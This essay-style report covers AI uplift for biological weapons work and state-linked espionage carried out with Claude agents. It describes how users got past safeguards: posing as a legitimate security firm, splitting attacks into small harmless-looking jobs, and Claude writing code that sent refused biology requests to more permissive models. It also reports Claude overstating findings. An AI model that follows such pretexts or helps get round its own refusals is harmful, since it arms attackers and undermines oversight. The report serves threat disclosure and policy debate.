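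AI helps beginners much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that accuracy on a range of biology tests was about 5 per cent for novices with only the internet and just over 17 per cent for novices with AI models. The paper describes the second group as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The exception was a set of long-form virology tasks, on which the group with AI scored 53 per cent and the group without it 58.

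These results are compatible with the laboratory trial. An on-screen test only measures whether the answer is right, but someone in a laboratory also has to carry out the work, notice when it goes wrong and try again. The test also does not measure how often a beginner in a laboratory would think to ask the right question.

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. On a different set of questions, about laboratory protocols, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8 per cent in February 2026, compared with 54 per cent for experts. OpenAI has also used a model in a real laboratory to improve a common method of joining pieces of DNA. It chose that method partly because all the components can be controlled. This is not true of work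 with living cells, so the success may not carry over to the less controlled tasks that most of the novices failed.

AI may help people more if they can already spot its mistakes. In trials that Anthropic ran for its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote better virology protocols with a model than with the internet alone, scoring 0.64 against 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the plans in these trials was fully workable. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts with laboratory work.

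### Forecasts, and the trial nobody has repeated

The result surprised most specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. The virologists did worst, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

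The same people estimated the chance that humans would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This small drop seems about right, because the trial found no large effect but could easily have missed a moderate one.

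The forecasters expected about 7 per cent of the AI group to finish if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. Nobody had published such a repeat by early October 2026, so the best evidence on novices in a laboratory concerns models more than a year old. The main obstacle is time rather than money. The biosecurity researcher Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes for METR that it cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for over a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running.

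### What developers have concluded

Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards before anyone knew the trial's result. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. According to the *System card*, the company's report on its tests of the model, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, a rating for systems that could help novices create known threats. OpenAI called this a precaution and acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could give such help.

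Anthropic has since adopted two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. hugobowne's *CB Threat Models* gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of that background, so the threshold covers people much like the participants in the Active Site trial. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of novel chemical and biological weapons.

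In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". The September card describes the model as having CB-1 capabilities, while in the June card Anthropic only treated Mythos 5 as having them. This may be a firmer claim or just a change of wording.

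Anthropic has changed its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a website that tracks companies' policies, the older version covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer one requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, and a model that can significantly help well-resourced attackers might have crossed the old threshold.

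Outsiders can do little to check these judgements. The group MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that the CB-2 decision depended on tests that need a lot of expert labour. Only Anthropic can see everything its model does without safeguards, and it has reasons to rate the model either high or low. A high rating is good publicity, as a threat report is, but it also means blocking paying customers.

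### Acting before proof

Righetti argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. A good classifier can take a team of engineers months to develop, and a trial takes longer than the time between one model and the next. If a company waits for proof, it may have to choose between delaying a release and releasing without protection. Using safeguards early also gives developers time to reduce false alarms. Righetti encourages people to work on more such trials, so he has an interest in the subject, but his argument for early safeguards doesn't depend on the trial having found any uplift.

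Sceptics can reply that the trial is the closest thing to a direct test of the 2025 precautions, and that it did not find the danger they were meant to guard against. The AI group had several models, including Claude Opus 4, which led Anthropic to adopt ASL-3. It still finished no more often than the internet group, so the specialists who expected a large effect were wrong. Ratings based on written answers could keep overstating the danger for the same reason that on-screen tests overstated what the novices could do.

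This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a rating as proof that beginners can now make weapons. It is a less convincing reason to drop the safeguards, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate and later models are much stronger.

The downsides of precaution also matter. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complains that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sends users of Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, to an older model. Some of those users are presumably doing medical research, and nobody seems to have measured how much the switch hinders them.

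A rough calculation shows how the two sides can reasonably disagree. The forecasters' later median was a 0.2 per cent chance of a very large outbreak in 2028. If safeguards on AI models would prevent one such outbreak in twenty (an invented figure), they would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $100 million a year if an outbreak costs $1 trillion. That would justify hiring many engineers, but perhaps not slowing biological research noticeably. However, the middle half of the forecasts in the first survey ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, which would put the value between $2.5 million and $500 million.

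The case for waiting is stronger when a developer can correct its mistake. A company that serves a model from its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial goes badly. Righetti thinks a few months of somewhat higher risk may then be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He does not extend this reasoning to releases that a developer cannot take back.

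## State-linked biologists who used Claude covertly

The laboratory trial measured how much AI helps people with almost no training. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on working biologists, most of them linked to state institutions, who had used Claude from places where the company does not offer it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which the biologists' research could have supported the development of biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

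Anthropic withholds the scientists' names, institutions and countries. It does not claim that they intended harm, and it fears that identifying them could endanger them. This is a fair reason, but withholding the details leaves outsiders with only the company's account. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* lists Russia, China and North Korea among the regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models.

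### Three projects on viruses

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property, on how well the chikungunya virus spreads and escapes the immune system. Chikungunya is mosquito-borne and can cause severe pain for months. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Partly for that reason, Anthropic kept investigating even though the classifier seemed to have blocked every exchange.

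The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform disguised where its traffic came from, used a service that keeps no record of conversations, and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that steered biology requests to more permissive models, because the developer had presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also gave editorial help with later write-ups of the chikungunya research, so the classifier had stopped one application but not the project. Anthropic does not name the Claude model involved. The physician Céline Gounder points out (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*) that it also doesn't name the competitor's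 model or say whether that model answered.

The second virus was highly pathogenic bird flu. About half of the people known to have caught it have died, but it does not yet spread efficiently between people. A researcher with a credible institutional background reached Claude through rented servers in the United States and an anonymous email address, and exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks. The researcher was studying how the virus adapts to mammals and how it causes severe disease outside the lungs and airways. Claude helped plan experiments, analyse data, interpret results and edit text.

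The researcher did all of this on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says this is because its classifiers block such work on stronger models, and it judges that the researcher got limited, mostly clerical help. "Clerical" seems to understate help with designing a study. Price could also partly explain the choice of models, since small models are cheaper and Anthropic doesn't report that the researcher tried a stronger one and failed. Still, when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 rather than a more powerful model, as one would expect if the safeguards were working.

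The third project concerned orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. A reseller's single account served more than a dozen unrelated people, one of whom had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, statistics and contingency plans. The application was for a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. Its stated aim was to understand how these viruses escape the immune system, with an explicit focus on making a virus milder. The classifier did not block it. Anthropic is concerned that the same knowledge would help someone keep a virus dangerous or make it more so. Gounder summarises the project as an attempt to help the viruses dodge immune defences, which nearly reverses the stated aim, an easy mistake to make when describing dual-use research.

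These users already had much of what Aum's biologists lacked, including scientific training and, in at least some cases, proper facilities. AI could save them time, but their research was possible without it. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, who had seen no example from Anthropic of work that scientists couldn't have done without AI. Eloit added that AI does make the methods accessible to more people.

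### Two projects on toxins

The other two researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins on a computer. One built a catalogue of toxins from venomous animals and software for designing variants of them. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered toxins that paralyse, and some of the possible products derive from substances under export control. Anthropic learned from the researcher's messages that the work was part of a state-supported programme.

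The other researcher redesigned a range of toxins for a national research programme, again with largely medical aims. The work also covered a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus that the World Health Organization lists as a priority because of its epidemic potential. This researcher used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the protein descriptions vague. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions. Anthropic does not say which models the researchers used.

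Both projects went ahead largely unimpeded, whereas the bird flu researcher had access only to weak models. Anthropic says this was by design. It had built the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, not to stop experts from designing new toxins. This makes some sense, because a toxin cannot spread between people as a flu virus can. But it also means that the classifier was least effective against highly skilled users.

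### Why a classifier cannot settle intent

A classifier can detect a dangerous subject or a stated plan to kill people. Some users are this open about their aims. Wain-Hobson cites a BBC article in which Google described a user who asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents. But Anthropic regards such openness as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated. A competent weapons scientist can ask exactly what a vaccine researcher would ask, and if the two conversations are identical, no amount of training will let a classifier tell them apart.

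Medical researchers have many good reasons to work with dangerous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed from parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Sometimes the user does not know what the research is for. Most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed that their work was basic or defensive. Ken Alibek, a senior official there who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the truth only when they were promoted into an inner circle. The rest believed what they said about their work, so even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged them.

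So a developer can only choose how much legitimate science to block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests diverted to Opus 5. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, which in Anthropic's own tests cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent. That mostly helped people with medical or educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology. Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5, but it drafted the orthopoxvirus application in an hour, so experts sent to it still get some help.

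The blocks also affect legitimate scientists. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that Claude could block even a comparison of the genomes of two Ebola strains, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek account of the journal's interviews. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post from soon after Fable 5's launch, an anonymous biologist argues that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk without good public evidence that its models are competent at biology, and that such claims may lead governments to restrict useful research. The complaint about evidence is less persuasive now that Anthropic has published laboratory results. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that outside organisations tested proteins Mythos 5.1 had designed to attach to 12 chosen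 targets, and that nearly half of the designs worked. The usual rate is 10 to 15 per cent. This shows skill at an early step in drug design, though it doesn't show that the model could help make a weapon.

### What the concealment proves

Anthropic denies that the cases show "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It takes them as evidence that state actors of concern are linked to significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before its release, went further. In Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he calls the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. But Anthropic has published nothing that establishes that these scientists were developing weapons. Jacob Klein, its head of threat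 intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. All the pathogens involved are current public health threats somewhere, and the US military also sponsors research on infectious diseases. To judge a project, he would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution, the funding and any other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. Andersen thinks many of the experiments, perhaps all, are basic biology.

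Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised risky research on pathogens, replies that the sceptics ignore the most suspicious fact, that all five users tried to hide their identities. Koblentz's checks depend on knowing who the researcher is.

Concealment is weaker evidence than this suggests, because nobody in an excluded country can use Claude without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 of the biologists who use Claude from such countries works for a weapons programme. All 100 have to hide their location, so learning that one of them did so leaves the chance at 1 per cent. A request to keep the names of toxins vague is more informative. If half of the weapons scientists make such requests, and one in twenty of the others, the chance that someone who does so works on weapons is

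(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9 per cent.

That would justify a closer look, but it is far from proof. There are innocent reasons for vagueness too, such as protecting unpublished results.

In a wider search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, which also suggests that most covert users are ordinary scientists. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic does not say how many. The five published cases, which Anthropic chose because they were notable and new, are therefore a poor guide to what a typical biologist in an excluded country does with Claude.

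### Checking the scientist as well as the request

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals Mythos 5.1 with looser limits on biology, while the other safeguards stay in place. The vetting covers who is asking and on behalf of which institution. This provides some of the context Koblentz would want, which no classifier can get from the text of a request. Anthropic also wants to retain data to spot misuse by people who pass the vetting.

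Vetting can confirm who someone is more easily than what they intend. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters of 2001, their sender was a US Army biodefence scientist, whom almost any vetting programme would have admitted. Monitoring after admission is therefore important, but Anthropic's customers want privacy. Earlier in September, Anthropic had announced that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until a new system was ready. Under that system, customers will store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. Fable 5.1 keeps its classifiers, so some safeguards remain. But the chikungunya platform had hidden its users' conversations by using a service without data retention, and a dishonest customer cannot be trusted to review its own records.

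For legitimate scientists, trusted access means paperwork, delay and dependence on a company's judgement. In September 2026 only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic planned to add others, including foreign partners. A European vaccine researcher had to wait, however good their record. Rules for scientists can also favour established institutions. Under a separate subscription plan described in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the person registering must be a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution.

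Researchers in excluded countries have no legitimate access to Claude. An expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder anonymously that the five cases are compatible with legitimate researchers getting around geographic blocks to get the same help as their American and European colleagues. Some of those researchers presumably study outbreaks that could spread to other countries. Weber defends the exclusion, arguing that Russia, China and North Korea still develop prohibited biological weapons. China's foreign ministry told reporters that it was unaware of Anthropic's report and that it opposes smears against the country. In June 2026 the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, according to Cremieux's guest author. The government lifted the suspension about three weeks later, according to *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026).

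Excluding whole countries harms honest scientists more than dishonest ones, because a biologist who obeys the rules loses all access, while the operator of the chikungunya platform lost a few days. The case for exclusion is strongest for capabilities that a weapons programme could not get elsewhere, and Anthropic says Fable 5 has some of these. The case is much weaker for help with statistics or writing, which many other models can provide.

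### Who should decide

Anthropic has a commercial interest in biology. It has built its own laboratory, plans to run drug programmes and is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. A company with closed models can also sell trusted access. But Anthropic's report is more believable because it includes unflattering admissions, such as that Claude wrote code to get around its own refusals.

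Several outside experts worried less about Anthropic's motives than about a private company making these decisions. Dnews reports that David Gillum of Arizona State University asks how much power technology companies should have over which research AI may support. Koblentz and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London want governments to regulate who can use powerful models for biology. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised Anthropic but did not work on the report, would rather companies kept publishing real cases. She also warns that people may be overestimating how much current models can help a weapons maker. Tom Inglesby, also of Johns Hopkins, credits Anthropic with catching and disclosing the cases, but points out that no US policy requires developers to test their models for such risks.

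Specialists also worry most about a different danger from the one in these cases. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years, and they saw the main threat in less-skilled actors and states. Vetting Claude's users would also do nothing about AI models built specifically for biology, which researchers from six universities warned in 2026 are often released without basic safety assessments. According to Wain-Hobson, the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy doubts that today's chatbots have greatly changed the threat from biological weapons, but thinks specialised models could.

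## State-linked espionage with AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Intent is easier to judge when someone breaks into a ministry's computers and copies its email than when a biologist studies a dangerous virus. Since September 2025, Anthropic has caught several groups using Claude as an agent for such break-ins, with Claude carrying out much of the attack itself. Anthropic calls these groups "Generative Threat Groups" (GTGs) and numbers them. It attributes GTG-1002 to the Chinese state and links GTG-20006 to Russian intelligence. It is less clear who GTG-10007 worked for.

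### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its product that lets Claude write and run programs. It spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts, and published its findings on 13 November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

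The operators had built a framework that split each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude at once. A person chose the target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported back, and a person decided whether to go ahead. Claude then broke in, collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened. Finally, it sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, and a person approved what to keep.

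Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with espionage. The operators avoided refusals by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Claude also saw each small job without the rest, so each one looked harmless.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours in a victim's database, and the operator's part took five to twenty minutes.

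Claude also made many mistakes. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified about the case to Congress in December 2025. He gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager, and acknowledged that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic caught the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.

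It is not clear what the 80 to 90 per cent measures. The security blogger mbgsec asks whether Anthropic counted lines of code or weighed the importance of each task. It does not seem to measure time, because the operator supplied only about 3 to 5 per cent of the hours in Anthropic's two examples, assuming the short reviews went with the short jobs. The figure probably leaves out building the framework. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Anthropic's Jacob Klein called this the hardest part of the system and said people did it.

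### Objections to Anthropic's account

Many security specialists complained that they could not check the report. Such reports usually include indicators of compromise, technical traces that other organisations can search for on their own networks, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products already detect the techniques it describes. A specialist who writes as djnn said the paper "smells like bullshit", as The Stack reports.

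Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others. This answers the complaint that Anthropic left defenders with nothing, but only for those who received the indicators, and the public still cannot check Anthropic's account. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber security agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the case but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in.

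When everyone relies on one source, its errors also spread. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, written after the December hearing, still gave the uncorrected rate. It also described the targets as American, although Graham had spoken of foreign governments and global companies.

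Other critics doubted that the model had been as independent as Anthropic claimed. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, from heise online, quotes the security researcher Daniel Card: "This Anthropic thing is a marketing stunt." In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen calls the operation a hybrid in which AI coordinated the work under human direction, and thinks that ordinary scripts could have been about as efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considers the attacks themselves trivial but finds the coordination alarming.

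Mitrokotsa's description fits Anthropic's own evidence well. People chose the targets, approved the break-ins and checked the results. But automating the work between those decisions is a large change. Even mbgsec, who scorns much of the report, concedes that an AI agent that can write a working exploit and then carry on inside the victim's network is a huge boost for attackers.

It is odd that a Chinese state group used an American service whose owner watches for abuse. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why, if China is doing so well in AI, its hackers need Anthropic. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected such a group to build something in-house. She suggested that the group wanted to be caught, to send Washington a message.

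Saade's explanation doesn't fit well with how the group behaved. The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and, according to Lee, used a private network to hide its location. A group that wanted publicity also could not count on Anthropic to provide it. More likely, Claude was better at the job than the alternatives, and the group needed only a few weeks of access. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed over its access to victims' networks to other teams. If so, the spying could have continued after the group lost its Claude accounts. Groups that use private models don't appear in Anthropic's records, so this case is weak evidence of what Chinese hackers usually prefer.

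The oddity could also mean that the group was not part of a state. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Those hours suggest an office in China, but they would fit a private contractor as well as a ministry. The overlap with earlier groups is better evidence of a state link, but Anthropic has not published the details. China's foreign ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

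Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta had published open-weight models, so he had an interest too. Anthropic did put the case to political use. In the same testimony, Graham urged Congress to keep advanced chips from China. Anthropic's political interest is a reason to want outside evidence, but not much of a motive to invent a campaign in which strangers tricked its own product.

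Very little evidence about GTG-1002 has come from outside Anthropic. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) and Senators Hassan and Ernst wrote letters about the campaign, but both letters took their facts from Anthropic. Graham testified under oath, which gave him more reason to be careful, but his testimony was not independent confirmation. No victim or government seems to have publicly confirmed the campaign.

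The general claim that Chinese hackers use AI has better support. The security firm Volexity reported in October 2025, with indicators, that a group it believed to be linked to China was using language models. Its reasons included the campaign's pace and some nonsensical decisions that a person would be unlikely to make. OpenAI also described suspected China-linked users that month. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) mentions malicious programs that query a language model while they run in order to avoid detection. These reports make the account of GTG-1002 more plausible but don't confirm its details.

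### GTG-20006 and the malware that agents rebuilt

GTG-20006, which Anthropic described in September 2026, spied mainly on Ukraine and on European governments and defence companies. One of the operators spoke Russian. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that ties GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a long-established espionage group. The US and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Midnight Blizzard Targets Travelers via Captive Portals*.

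The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, including details of an unannounced product. It took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also tried to get into the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

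GTG-20006's most notable innovation was using AI agents to help its malicious programs avoid detection. Security products often recognise such programs by features of their code, and attackers then have to spend time and money rewriting them. GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products could recognise its programs. If a product recognised one, the agents changed the program and tested it again until no product did.

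Anthropic documents that the group built this system and used Claude to alter and redeploy programs that defenders had spotted. It does not report how many times the agents did this, how long a rebuild took or how long the new version lasted. Its conclusion that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders is therefore an inference, and Anthropic itself writes that attackers can outpace defenders this way "at least in theory".

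People still directed the operation. Anthropic describes the operator in one passage as mainly refining the instructions that drove the agents, but elsewhere lists GTG-20006 as a case in which a human made each targeting decision. Some routine jobs, such as renewing stolen access, ran on a schedule with nobody involved. Different parts of the operation probably ran at different levels of autonomy.

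This case has much better outside support than GTG-1002. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and tampered with it. In July 2026, before Anthropic's report, Microsoft (2026) described the same method and attributed the attacks to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft dated the campaign to early May and had seen AI-assisted operations as early as February, according to CyberInsider.

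So a second company, with its own view of the attacks, confirms part of the story. The two companies may not have identified the culprit independently, since Anthropic cites public reporting for the link to Midnight Blizzard. The security firm ReliaQuest had linked a similar campaign to a group under the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft thinks the two groups share tactics but work separately. Even when specialists agree on the country, they can find it hard to say which service is responsible.

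### GTG-10007 and the two undergraduates

GTG-10007 was a team of Chinese speakers, probably living in Changsha. Two were undergraduates in computing and communications engineering. One operator had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking.

The team targeted roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. It took student data from an education-technology company and gained enough access to a retailer's systems to change them. It also took names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

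The team also ran a research programme to find zero-days. Agents examined the software of network equipment, guessed where flaws might be, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies in the team's laboratory. One such process recorded more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These may not all be real, because nobody outside the team appears to have checked them, and Claude had exaggerated its findings for GTG-1002. In its laboratory, the team did confirm several new flaws in a major security product.

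Thirteen more agents ran on a schedule to collect public material, including military doctrine and US government contract notices, and another process turned the material into something like intelligence reports. Anthropic thinks the subjects matched a state's intelligence priorities. It calls the whole operation espionage but does not name a state agency behind it.

The rest of the evidence is mixed. Although the agents scanned organisations around the world, Anthropic reports that the team's hands-on intrusions all targeted victims in China. It does not explain how this fits with the records from Southeast Asia, which an automated process perhaps retrieved. A Chinese intelligence service might hire such a team, and states do spy on companies at home. But the students might also have been practising, building a portfolio for job interviews or hoping to sell what they found. Anthropic can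 see what they asked Claude to do, but that may not show who, if anyone, was paying them.

### How agents change the cost of espionage

For most of its history, hacking has needed a lot of skilled labour. Somebody has to study each target, try different ways in, keep track of stolen passwords and read the stolen data. AI agents reduce the labour needed in three main ways.

AI agents can let one operator work on more targets in parallel. If AI does a share *a* of the work on each target, an operator with the same number of hours can handle 1/(1 − *a*) times as many targets. That is twice as many when half the work is automated, five times as many at 80 per cent and ten times as many at 90 per cent. Graham's ten-person team therefore corresponds to the top of Anthropic's range, and the bottom would give a team of five. The share automated matters a lot for the number of victims one person can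 manage, although Live Science concludes that the importance of GTG-1002 does not depend on whether Claude did 50 or 90 per cent of the work.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to build the framework. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on one target takes a skilled person 40 hours, that AI cuts this to 4, and that the framework takes 400 hours to build. Thirty targets then take 400 + 30 × 4 = 520 hours instead of 1,200, a reduction of 57 per cent. With 300 targets, the total is 1,600 hours instead of 12,000, a reduction of 87 per cent. If checking Claude's false claims adds 4 hours per target, the thirty targets take 640 hours rather than 520.

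This helps explain why the early case involved a well-resourced group and why the technique may spread to groups with fewer resources. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, anyone could download attack frameworks that did much the same job as GTG-1002's. In the example, someone who gets the framework free saves 90 per cent even with only thirty targets.

Agents also make it easier to keep track of a campaign, which can last for months. A human team loses track of what it has tried when staff leave or change shifts. GTG-10007 kept its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions from one session to the next, so its agents could resume in the middle of a campaign. GTG-1002's agents wrote records that let one operator take over from another. Such records can also help investigators who obtain them.

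The remaining saving comes from shorter delays after detection, and its size depends on how good the defender is. If defenders take 30 days to recognise a malicious program and attackers take 30 days to rewrite it, the program is usable half the time. If agents rewrite it in one day, it is usable 97 per cent of the time, about twice as much. But if defenders recognise each version after one day, the same faster rewriting raises the usable time from 3 per cent to 50 per cent, about fifteen times as much. Rapid rewriting therefore helps attackers most against defenders who are quick to recognise malicious code. It helps much less against defenders who watch for suspicious behaviour, such as an employee's account copying thousands of messages at night, because a rewritten program still has to steal the email.

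Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, sees another advantage for attackers. He argues that the early stages of GTG-1002's attacks took place inside Anthropic's service, where the victims' security staff could not see them. This is true of writing an exploit, which never touches the victim's network, but not of much of the reconnaissance, because scanning an organisation's systems means sending traffic to them.

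Lee also puts the speed advantage of AI-driven attacks at 47 times. He describes this as half of an estimate of 120 to 158 times, but half would be 60 to 79. The 120 to 158 estimate comes from tests and research rather than from espionage campaigns, where operators pause to check results and choose their next step.

### What AI added for states with skilled hackers

China and Russia had very capable hackers before AI agents could run an intrusion. In February 2026 Google disrupted a suspected Chinese espionage group that it had tracked since 2017. Google's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes the group's campaign against telecommunications companies and governments in dozens of countries on four continents. Google found 53 victims, according to Decipher's *Google Disrupts ‘Prolific, Elusive’ China-Linked Actor* (2026), compared with only a handful of successful break-ins by GTG-1002.

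For such states, AI seems so far to have added labour rather than new kinds of attack. The operations in Anthropic's September report relied on stolen passwords, deceptive emails and equipment whose owners had not installed updates. Anthropic writes that none depended on a technique that defenders had never seen. Extra labour is still valuable to an intelligence service, which has too few people who can do this work and so leaves many targets alone. If each attempt takes little enough staff time, the service can go after more of them, such as a small supplier of drone parts.

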